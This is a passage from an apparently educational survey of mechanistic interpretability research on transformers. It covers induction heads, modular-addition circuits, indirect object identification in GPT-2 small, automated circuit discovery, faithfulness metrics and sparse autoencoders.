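A head in layer 1, the previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity into a separate part of the stream. At position 4, the induction head in layer 2 computes its query from the current token, "red", and its keys from the part of the stream where the previous-token head wrote. The best match is at position 2, because "red" came just before it, so the induction head attends there. Its OV circuit copies the token at that position, raising the logit of "fox".

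The same steps work for any tokens, so the mechanism should also work on meaningless text. Elhage and colleagues confirmed this on random sequences of tokens repeated three times. The weights also had the form that matching and copying require. They later corrected a diagram of the connections between heads, which a software error had distorted. Two of the induction heads also used a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the circuit was somewhat more complicated than they had first reported.

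Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, which they defined as predicting tokens better late in a text than early in it. They measured in-context learning by comparing the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

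They followed 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, the difference in loss rose quickly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. A difference of 0.4 means the typical probability of the correct token is about one and a half times as high late in the text as early in it. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the change left a visible bump in the overall loss curve. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, showed no such change.

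Two things that appear together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened. They altered the architecture so that each key could blend in the key of the previous token:

k(j) → c · k(j) + (1 − c) · k(j−1)

Training sets c to a value between 0 and 1. The change replaces the previous-token head, so an induction head needs only one layer. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than they did without the change. In small models without MLPs, ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning.

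The evidence is weaker for larger models. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, and they described their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models as correlational. Models may be learning to combine heads across layers in general at this point in training, with induction heads as only one result. But in the largest model, some heads that copied random sequences also did more abstract matching. One attended to the corresponding word in a translation. Another, given lines labeled by category, such as a month followed by an animal, put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category.

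Olsson and colleagues could not fully explain why the difference in loss was about 0.4 in models of very different sizes. They also found one induction head whose removal had the opposite of the expected effect. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied how these heads form in a simplified transformer trained on a minimal task. They proved that training changes the model's weights within a space of only 19 dimensions. In their experiments, three of those dimensions accounted for the formation of an induction head, and the time the head took to form grew with the square of the context length.

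### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a model that calculates something new, whereas induction heads copy information already in the text. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add two numbers modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model soon fitted these perfectly but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

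The model places the numbers around a circle and adds them by adding angles. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The calculation has three steps:

1. The embedding turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
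3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute
   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)
   and add this to the logit of c.

The last expression reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. Sums of 113 or more need no special treatment, because 113 steps make a whole number of turns around the circle.

A single frequency would give some wrong answers almost as high a score as the right one. The model used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table compares the right answer with one that is 8 too large, assuming for simplicity that all the frequencies have equal weight.

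| Frequency | Right answer | Answer too large by 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | 1.40 |

At frequency 14 the two are nearly tied (the wrong answer scores 0.998), but the other frequencies separate them.

Nanda and colleagues found this structure throughout the model. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the logits. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic formula in sines and cosines at a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation. Such formulas contain the products required for step 2.

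Interventions gave stronger evidence. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten directions in the neurons' activations that carry the five cosines and five sines raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing.

Knowing the algorithm also let Nanda and colleagues see what happened before the jump in accuracy. They measured the loss with only the five frequencies, and again with those frequencies removed. Up to about pass 1,400, the model memorized its training examples. From then until about pass 9,400, the circuit gradually formed, although accuracy on new pairs stayed low. The jump came afterwards, as weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed what the model had memorized. A capability that appears suddenly in tests may therefore have been developing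 inside the model for some time. However, the measurements could not give advance warning of a jump because they used frequencies found in the finished model, and the researchers had no general way to predict when one would come.

The explanation of modular addition covered one trained network, and others may solve the task differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier findings that changing the training settings can produce a qualitatively different mechanism. It also reports that one-layer MLP-only networks used about half as many frequencies as there are possible input numbers, far more than transformers did. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the analysis to other group operations, the family that includes modular addition, to test whether networks converge on the same solution.

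Multiplication modulo a prime seemed to require a messier algorithm than addition, because the trained networks appeared to use all the frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the choice of coordinates. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of a single base, so a network can multiply by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, the network uses only a few frequencies and adds the exponents by the same method as in modular addition. A network can therefore look uninterpretable just because researchers have described it in the wrong coordinates.

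### Identifying the indirect object

Researchers first found both of these circuits in small models they had trained for the purpose. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) instead studied GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The model had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer here is "Mary", the name that appears only once. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3% of such sentences, by 3.56 on average.

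Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using a method they called path patching. They ran the model on a sentence, but replaced the output of one head with its output on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. They held the other heads at their original values so that the change could affect the logits only directly. If the gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John" shrank, the head was helping to produce it. They then used the same method to find earlier heads that affected those heads. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

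| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and send a similar signal |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
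| Name mover | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | At the final "to", attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over when researchers remove the name movers |

The "S" stands for the subject of the second clause, here "John". Wang and colleagues tested whether the name movers copy names in general by applying these heads' OV circuits to many names. The input name was among the five highest logits over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

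They also separated two kinds of information that the S-inhibition heads might send: which name to avoid, and which position to avoid. Patching in outputs from altered sentences changed the gap between the two names roughly according to

gap ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each variable is 1 when that information is correct and −1 when it points to the other name. With both at −1, the measured gap was −3.16, so the model preferred "John". The heads therefore depend more on a name's position in the sentence than on the name itself. The induction heads help provide this position information instead of predicting the next token, so a head's usual function was not enough to determine its role here.

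Wang and colleagues then replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average on sentences with unrelated names. In this test of faithfulness, the circuit alone kept 87% of the gap. But when they removed all three name movers, the gap fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. An ablation with little effect therefore does not show that a component was unused. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads arose from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, but did not test this.

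They therefore added a test of completeness, which checks whether the circuit and the full model still perform alike after the same heads are removed from both. The circuit passed for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the sets that would do the most damage, they found some for which the two differed by as much as 3.09, almost the size of the original gap, which showed that the circuit was missing something important.

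Under this explanation, the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, so Wang and colleagues predicted that repeating the other name as well would cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while mentioning "John" a third time lowered it to 0.4%. They acknowledged that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, and that they did not fully understand how the model processed them.

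They also left the MLPs unexplained. The model still worked when they removed almost any single MLP, but it failed completely when they removed every MLP after the first layer.

The circuit has since become a standard example, so well known that a language model can describe it on request. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a GPT-5 answer that explains the classes of heads and identifies many of the heads by number, with a few mistakes. An AI system that appears to discover this circuit may therefore only be repeating what it learned in training.

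### Why tracing by hand did not scale

By 2023 researchers had good evidence that trained transformers contain algorithms people can understand, and that some of these algorithms occur in many models. They had found induction heads in models of many sizes and in a larger circuit in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues took their results as evidence that large models could be understood mechanistically.

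But each explanation covered very little. The circuit in GPT-2 small accounted for sentences built from 15 templates, with one-token names. Wang and colleagues also took a preliminary look at the next larger model, GPT-2 medium, and found that some of the heads directly affecting the output did not attend to the two names, so the explanation would not carry over directly. Nanda and colleagues wrote that even their one-layer network had taken significant manual work to explain, and that larger models would require automated methods.

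The other difficulty was that researchers had no units in which to describe what MLPs compute. MLPs contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but the successful analyses of language models had dealt almost entirely with attention heads. In a February 2023 update to the work of Elhage and colleagues, coauthor Chris Olah called the lack of progress on MLPs its biggest weakness. He cited new evidence that typical neurons in language models are polysemantic, like the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1. Automation could speed up the search for important heads, but more labor would not have solved the problem with MLPs.

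## Finding circuits by search and testing whether they are right, 2022 to 2026

Much of the work of tracing a circuit by hand is repeating one experiment, activation patching, on one part of the model after another. From 2022 on, researchers wrote programs to automate this repetition. They also developed stricter tests for circuits proposed by either people or programs.

### Activation patching

Activation patching tests a part of a model by copying its activation from one run into another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in":

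1. Run the model on the first prompt (the clean prompt) and store the activation of one component, such as an attention head.
2. Run the model on the second prompt (the altered prompt) without changing anything.
3. Run it on the altered prompt again, but replace the component's activation with the stored one.

Suppose we measure the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". This difference is 3.0 on the clean prompt, −1.0 on the altered prompt and 2.0 after patching. The patch has recovered

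(2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 3.0 / 4.0 = 75%

of the effect of changing the prompt. This doesn't mean that the component does 75% of the work. If three components pass the same information along in sequence, patching any of them may recover 75%. The result also depends on the choice of altered prompt. Both prompts here call for the name of a city, so patching between them can't reveal which parts of the model determine that a city comes next.

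Researchers can also patch in the other direction, from the altered run into the clean one. This tests whether the model needs the component, while the first direction tests whether the component's activation is enough to change the answer. The two tests can give different results when other components can do the same job.

### Searching for a circuit automatically

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, identified three steps in earlier researchers' work. Earlier researchers chose a behavior, with prompts and a way to measure it, then chose the units to study, such as attention heads and MLPs, and then patched repeatedly to remove everything unnecessary. Conmy and colleagues automated the third step with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery).

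ACDC treats the model as a graph. An edge joins each component to every later one, because later components read whatever earlier ones have added to the residual stream. Patching an edge changes what one component receives from another and leaves every other component's input from it alone. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the whole graph and choose a threshold τ.
2. Go through the components from the output back to the input.
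3. For each edge entering a component, replace the signal it carries with the signal from the altered prompt, keeping all earlier removals in place.
4. If this makes the output worse by less than τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.

ACDC measures how much worse the reduced model is by the KL divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where p is the full model's probability for each token and q is the reduced model's. The divergence is zero when the two models give the same probabilities. ACDC removes an edge if doing so raises the divergence by less than the threshold τ. If τ is 0.05 and the divergence is 0.10, ACDC removes an edge whose removal raises it to 0.12 but keeps one whose removal raises it to 0.30.

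One test of ACDC used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and these edges included all five types of component in their circuit.

ACDC can miss parts of a circuit. If either of two edges can carry a necessary signal, removing the first makes no difference, so ACDC deletes it, and the second then becomes essential. The finished circuit shows only one of the model's two routes, and the order of testing determines which one. ACDC also tended to miss components that work against the behavior, such as the negative name movers in the indirect object identification circuit. It recovered some circuits only with particular metrics and replacement activations.

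Conmy and colleagues also tested ACDC and two other search methods on networks whose weights they had reset. All three methods reproduced the behavior of trained networks much better than that of reset ones, but the other two could partly reproduce the reset networks' behavior, so they may be more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

### Attribution patching

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2023, estimates the effects of all the edges together. If e is the signal on an edge and L is the quantity being measured, then

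L(after patching) − L(clean) ≈ (e_altered − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

The last term is the slope of L with respect to e on the clean prompt. A single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, gives this slope for every edge, so estimates for all the edges together take one run on each prompt and one backward pass.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, ranked edges by the size of these estimates and kept the highest-ranked ones. On three tasks whose circuits people had already traced, the method matched those circuits better than ACDC overall, though ACDC did better on one task.

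The estimates themselves were poor. In a small model that completes Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects and tended to be about twice as large. Such errors can arise even in a single neuron with output L = ReLU(e), where e = −1 on the clean prompt and e = 2 on the altered one. Patching raises L from 0 to 2, but the slope at e = −1 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. If we swap the prompts, the slope is 1 and the estimate is −3, while the true change is −2.

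A refinement called EAP-IG averages slopes at several points between the two inputs. In the example, the slope is 1 over two thirds of the way and 0 over the rest, so the average is 2/3 and the estimate is 3 × 2/3 = 2, which is correct. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which accounts for how the slope changes. Syed and colleagues got better results by using attribution patching to discard most edges, then running ACDC on the rest.

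Other methods use gradient descent to learn which edges to keep. They usually find smaller circuits, according to Barez and colleagues, but the result can depend on random variation and on settings such as the learning rate.

### What a circuit has to pass

The most common test is faithfulness, in which researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues' score of 87% came from the formula

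faithfulness = circuit's logit difference / full model's logit difference

The full model always scores 100%, so a high score means little unless the circuit is much smaller.

Minimality requires every part of the circuit to contribute. Because backup heads can compensate for a removed head, Wang and colleagues accepted a head if removing it mattered after they had removed some other set of heads. Completeness requires the circuit to include everything the model uses for the behavior, and testing for it exposed gaps in their circuit. Circuits rarely do well on all these tests. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in behavior, and they recommend comparing each circuit with random sets of components of the same size.

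A circuit can pass these tests even if nobody knows what its parts compute. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests an explanation of what each part computes. If the explanation treats two inputs as equivalent for some component, swapping that component's activation between them should not change the model's behavior.

Network A from the XOR example has the output y = h1 − 2·h2. Suppose we claim that h1 represents "at least one input is on". Under this claim, (0,1) and (1,1) are equivalent for h1. If we run the network on (0,1) but take h1 from (1,1), the output changes from 1 to 2, so the claim fails if the exact output matters. If only whether the output exceeds one half matters, the claim passes this swap and every other one. The claim that h1 counts the inputs that are on passes by both standards, since only (0,1) and (1,0) have equal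 counts and h1 is 1 for both.

In its full form, causal scrubbing treats every path through the model separately. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the method often requires too much compute to be practical.

Causal abstraction, a framework from Geiger and colleagues, starts from a complete candidate algorithm and matches each of its variables to part of the network. Researchers then set a variable to the value it has on another input, patch the matching activation with its value from that same input, and check whether the algorithm and the network give the same output. For example, the algorithm "at least one, and not both" has a variable "both" that can be matched to h2. On the input (0,1), changing "both" to its value from (1,1) makes the algorithm output 0. Patching h2 with its value from (1,1) makes the network give 1 − 2 = −1, which is below one half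 and so counts as 0, the same as the algorithm's output.

The proportion of such cases in which they agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) write in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that a score of 100% shows that the algorithm describes the network under the interventions that researchers tried. Because a variable may be spread over many neurons, Geiger's group also developed distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find the directions to patch.

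### Scores that depend on the ablation

Researchers who ablate everything outside a circuit can replace those activations with zeros, averages or activations from another prompt. They can replace a component's whole output or only certain edges, and do so at every token or only at some. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

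They then varied these choices for the indirect object identification circuit. Ablating edges instead of whole components raised the median score from near the original 87% to well over 100%, even though ablating edges at specific tokens matches the proposed circuit most closely. Ablating at every token lowered the scores, while using more prompts to compute the averages raised them.

A circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2 / 2.5 = 80%. Averaging the percentages for each prompt gives (50% + 200%) / 2 = 125%. Wang and colleagues used the first calculation, and the second gives their circuit a considerably higher score.

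Large errors in opposite directions can also cancel out, giving an average near 100%. On a few prompts, the circuit's score reached tens of thousands of percent. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports scores of 348% for a circuit in one model and 7% for a circuit in another.

The type of ablation can change which circuit is correct, as well as its score. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program that computes what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only token positions. These are the same for every input, so replacing the edge's signal with its value from another prompt changes nothing, and the edge doesn't belong in the circuit. If the signal is replaced with zeros instead, the position information is lost, so the edge belongs. Conmy and colleagues had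 searched using activations from other prompts but scored the results against the circuit that is correct when ablating with zeros. When Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation for both, all three search methods found the circuit perfectly.

A faithfulness score is meaningful only with a description of the ablation. In GPT-2 small, replacing activations with zeros tests whether the circuit can determine both that a name comes next and which name it is. Replacing them with averages preserves the information that a name comes next, so it tests only the choice of name.

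### Patching can open an unused pathway

Researchers who want to locate a single variable often patch only one direction of a component's activation. For a direction v of length 1, the patched activation is

h + (v·h′ − v·h) v

where h′ is the activation from the other prompt. Makelov and colleagues built a small network to show how this can mislead. Its hidden units are h = (x, 0, x) and its output is y = 2·h2 + h3, so the output always equals x. Only h3 carries the signal. The output ignores h1, and h2 is zero for every input.

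When we patch from x′ = 5 into x = 1, patching h1 alone or h2 alone doesn't change the output. But patching along the direction halfway between them, (1, 1, 0)/√2, changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. The difference in h1, which normally doesn't affect the output, has activated h2, which is normally inactive.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that represents which of the two names comes first. They searched the MLP in layer 8, which appeared to play little part in the circuit, and separately searched the residual stream after that layer.

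| Patched activation | Fall in the logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that later weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that later weights ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of more than 100% means that the model scores the wrong name higher than the right one on average. Without the ignored part, the direction in the residual stream keeps nearly all of its effect, while the direction in the MLP loses most of its effect. Patching the whole MLP slightly helps the model give the right answer.

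Wu and colleagues reject the term "illusion" and regard these results as discoveries about how networks distribute information. In the small network, the choice of units is arbitrary, and Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden layer would give the mixed direction the role of h3. For GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues argue that a patch that changes only 4.2% of answers has failed to find anything. Makelov and colleagues consider the logit difference more informative, because several components share this work and a component that moves the difference by half is important.

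The MLP might instead contain two signals about the names that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible because their results suggest that such directions exist in almost every MLP between two components that communicate. The distinction may not matter to someone who only wants to control the output. But if patching the whole component has no similar effect, a patch along one direction is weak evidence about what the model normally does.

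### Several explanations that pass

Better experiments may still leave more than one explanation, as in the small networks that Méloux and colleagues trained on logic gates. The stricter tests of causal abstraction did not remove the ambiguity. Networks with hidden layers of five neurons had a median of 3,700 ways to match an algorithm to the network, and across all sizes, fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one.

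They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and searched only its last few small layers. These layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced the behavior. Each of these circuits could follow any valid circuit in the earlier layers.

Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network, including why some parts can be left out. They also acknowledge that a unique explanation may be unattainable, and compare this to classical mechanics, where two formulations with different basic quantities make the same predictions.

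### Benchmarks

Researchers can check a search method against a known answer by building the circuit into the model. Tracr, a compiler from 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, as in the model that counts "x". These models are exact, but tiny and untrained. InterpBench (2024) provides small, partly synthetic models with specified circuits. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2025, provides shared tasks for comparing methods that find circuits and methods that locate an algorithm's variables. It ranks circuit-finding methods by combining faithfulness scores across tasks, so its rankings depend on how reliable those scores are.

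Circuits traced by hand are a less reliable standard for judging search results. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on new prompts, replacing everything outside the circuit with activations from other prompts. The circuit for indirect object identification gave the same answer as the full model 99% of the time, but the one for completing Python documentation did so only 34% of the time. Some automatically discovered circuits of that size did slightly better.

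### When the better score goes to the worse circuit

Geng and colleagues mainly tested whether faithfulness scores identify the better of two circuits. They compared pairs of equally sized circuits, scoring each circuit's faithfulness by KL divergence and then measuring how often its answers on new prompts were correct or matched the full model's. A pair is misranked when the circuit with the better faithfulness score does worse on the new prompts. They varied the ablation used for the faithfulness score, but on the new prompts they always ablated by substituting activations from other prompts.

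The table shows results for circuits that four search methods found in pretrained language models. The loss is the average difference in performance on the new prompts within misranked pairs, in percentage points.

| Search method | Misranked, other prompts | Loss | Misranked, zeros | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 15.9% | 1.8 | 44.1% | 4.1 |
| Attribution patching, averaged slopes | 24.4% | 1.1 | 37.6% | 1.4 |
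| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 | 39.9% | 1.4 |
| Learned selection of edges | 13.2% | 2.0 | 42.9% | 11.8 |

With activations from other prompts, choosing by the score was usually right, and wrong choices lost only a point or two on average. Some disagreement is expected, because KL divergence compares whole probability distributions and the other measure depends only on answers. The score was much less reliable with zeros. The problem also appeared when Geng and colleagues made the pairs themselves by swapping parts in and out of known circuits, so it doesn't come only from the search.

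They attribute the misranking partly to ablation, which changes the inputs to the circuit's own components. A circuit may score well because it can handle those unusual inputs. To test this, they took 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness had persistently misranked and restored some of the full model's signals outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking, and the correction held on new prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough.

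Geng and colleagues selected these pairs for their errors, so the 96% does not apply to circuits in general. They also judged which circuit was better only by the circuits' answers. Two circuits may agree with the model equally often even if only one of them resembles the computation the model normally performs.

### From an effect to a mechanism

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out what researchers may conclude from results like these. It distinguishes information that is present from information that the model uses. It also separates the question of whether a component matters from the question of what it does, since several accounts of the component's role may predict the same effect when researchers change its activation.

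They take an example from neuroscience, where temporarily silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's singing at once, but the singing recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing also disturbs other regions that receive signals from it, so the immediate effect exaggerates what the silenced region contributes. Backup heads can cause the opposite error, making an ablation understate what a component contributes.

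Hu and colleagues recommend identifying a component's role by stating the operation it is supposed to perform, then predicting which later activations an intervention will change, how it will change them, and which it will leave unchanged. For the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, for example, patching in the opposite position signal should redirect the name mover heads' attention as well as change the final answer.

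We may know what each part of a circuit does without knowing how the parts depend on one another. In mice preparing a movement, activity in each half of the brain predicts that movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. It took both experiments to show that either side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

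Hu and colleagues also recommend checking what stays the same across training runs and models. They cite findings that a circuit's algorithm can stay fairly consistent while the particular heads change. Describing the algorithm may therefore apply more widely than listing the heads, provided the tests can tell one algorithm from another.

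## Superposition and sparse autoencoders, 2022 to 2026

By 2022 researchers could say what many attention heads did, but they had no comparable units for MLPs, because many neurons are polysemantic. Olah and colleagues had suggested that superposition explained this, and researchers first tested the idea in very small networks. They then adapted an older technique, the sparse autoencoder, to separate the overlapping features. Sparse autoencoders dominated the field in 2024, until comparisons with much simpler methods changed many researchers' minds about them.

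### More features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks to squeeze a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. The input x has one entry per feature. Each entry is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network computes

h = W x, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where h is the compressed activation. Each column of W is one feature's direction, and the network uses the same directions to read the features back. Training minimizes Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

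Suppose there are five features and two dimensions. If the features are active most of the time, the network stores only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. Without the ReLU, it does this no matter how rare the features are, because in a linear network the errors from overlapping directions always outweigh the benefit of storing extra features. With the ReLU, the network stores all five if they are equally important and each is active 5% of the time. Their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon.

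In this example, the features A to E have directions of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart. The dot product of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.309 for neighbors and −0.809 for non-neighbors. We read a feature by taking the dot product of its direction with h, and we count it as active if this score is above 0.309. In the network, a bias of −0.309 followed by the ReLU has the same effect. The table shows the scores when each active feature has strength 1.

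| Active | A | B | C | D | E | Read as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.000 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 | A |
| A and B | 1.309 | 1.309 | −0.500 | −1.618 | −0.500 | A and B |
| A and C | 0.191 | 0.618 | 0.191 | −0.500 | −0.500 | B |

When only A is active, its neighbors reach the threshold but don't pass it, so the reading is correct. The reading is also correct when A and B are both active, though their scores are too high. When A and C are active, both score 0.191 and go undetected, while B scores 0.618 and appears to be active. A better readout couldn't fix this, because the directions for A and C add up to exactly the vector that B alone would produce at a strength of 0.618.

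Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that each one is usually inactive. If each of the five features is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, then 90% of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one. In only 5%, the active features are just a confusing pair like A and C. If each feature is instead active half the time, only 16% of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one, and more than half have three or more.

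Elhage and colleagues also measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1. For the pentagon, the sum is 1 + 2(0.309)² + 2(0.809)² = 2.5, so each feature gets two fifths of a dimension, and the five together fill both dimensions. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the fractions clustered at a few values, such as 1/2 for pairs of features pointing in opposite directions and 2/3 for three features arranged in a triangle. As features became rarer, networks switched abruptly from one arrangement to another. Features that tended to occur together got nearly perpendicular directions when there was room, which reduces errors like the one with A and C.

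As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to small, deliberately chosen changes in the input. But networks could compute with features in superposition, at least for a function as simple as the absolute value. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggested that a real network may be a noisy simulation of a much larger one with a neuron for every feature.

Their experiments show that superposition can happen, but it was unclear how much of this would carry over to language models. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for superposition. If a network with two neurons represents two features with the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, but there is no superposition, since a rotation separates the features completely. Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and some researchers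 argued in 2026 that the field had misdiagnosed it.

### Learning a dictionary of features

If activations are sums of a few directions from a large set, it may be possible to learn the set from the activations alone. Neuroscientists and engineers studied this problem, called sparse dictionary learning, in the 1990s. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tackles it with a small neural network:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

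ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The vector z has one entry for each learned feature and many more entries than h has dimensions. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The reconstruction ĥ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation in z, plus a constant vector b_dec. W_enc and b_enc determine when each feature activates.

Training runs the language model on a large amount of text, records the activations at one location, and adjusts the SAE's weights to minimize the average of

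|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ zᵢ

The squared distance penalizes poor reconstructions. The sum, called the L1 penalty, discourages active features, and λ sets how much reconstruction quality to give up for sparsity. Counting the active features would be more direct, but the count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it. Training usually holds each column of W_dec at length 1. Otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by making z smaller and the columns longer, without using fewer features.

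Suppose an SAE has learned the five directions of the pentagon, and it receives the activation that A and C produce together. It can reconstruct this activation perfectly either with A and C at strength 1 each, for a penalty of 2λ, or with B alone at strength 0.618, for a penalty of 0.618λ. The loss is lower with B, which is wrong here but usually a good guess if features are sparse.

The L1 penalty also makes feature activations too small. If a single feature has true strength v and the SAE gives it activation z, the loss is (v − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = v − λ/2. With v = 1 and λ = 0.2, the SAE gives 0.9.

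Later versions of the SAE avoid this shrinkage. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, and simply keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the others to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature, leaves values above the threshold unchanged and sets the others to zero. Its penalty is the number of active features, and training uses an approximate slope in place of the missing one. Suppose W_enc h + b_enc is (0.9, 0.4, 0.3, −0.2):

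| Version | Feature activations |
|---|---|
| ReLU | (0.9, 0.4, 0.3, 0) |
| TopK with k = 1 | (0.9, 0, 0, 0) |
| JumpReLU with all thresholds at 0.35 | (0.9, 0.4, 0, 0) |

TopK SAEs fix the number of active features, k, in advance, commonly between 32 and 150, so simple and complicated inputs get the same number. Batch TopK instead fixes the average number over a batch of inputs. Barez and colleagues report that JumpReLU SAEs give the best reconstructions for a given level of sparsity but need the most tuning. They add that better reconstructions don't reliably make an SAE more useful.

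### From thousands of features to millions

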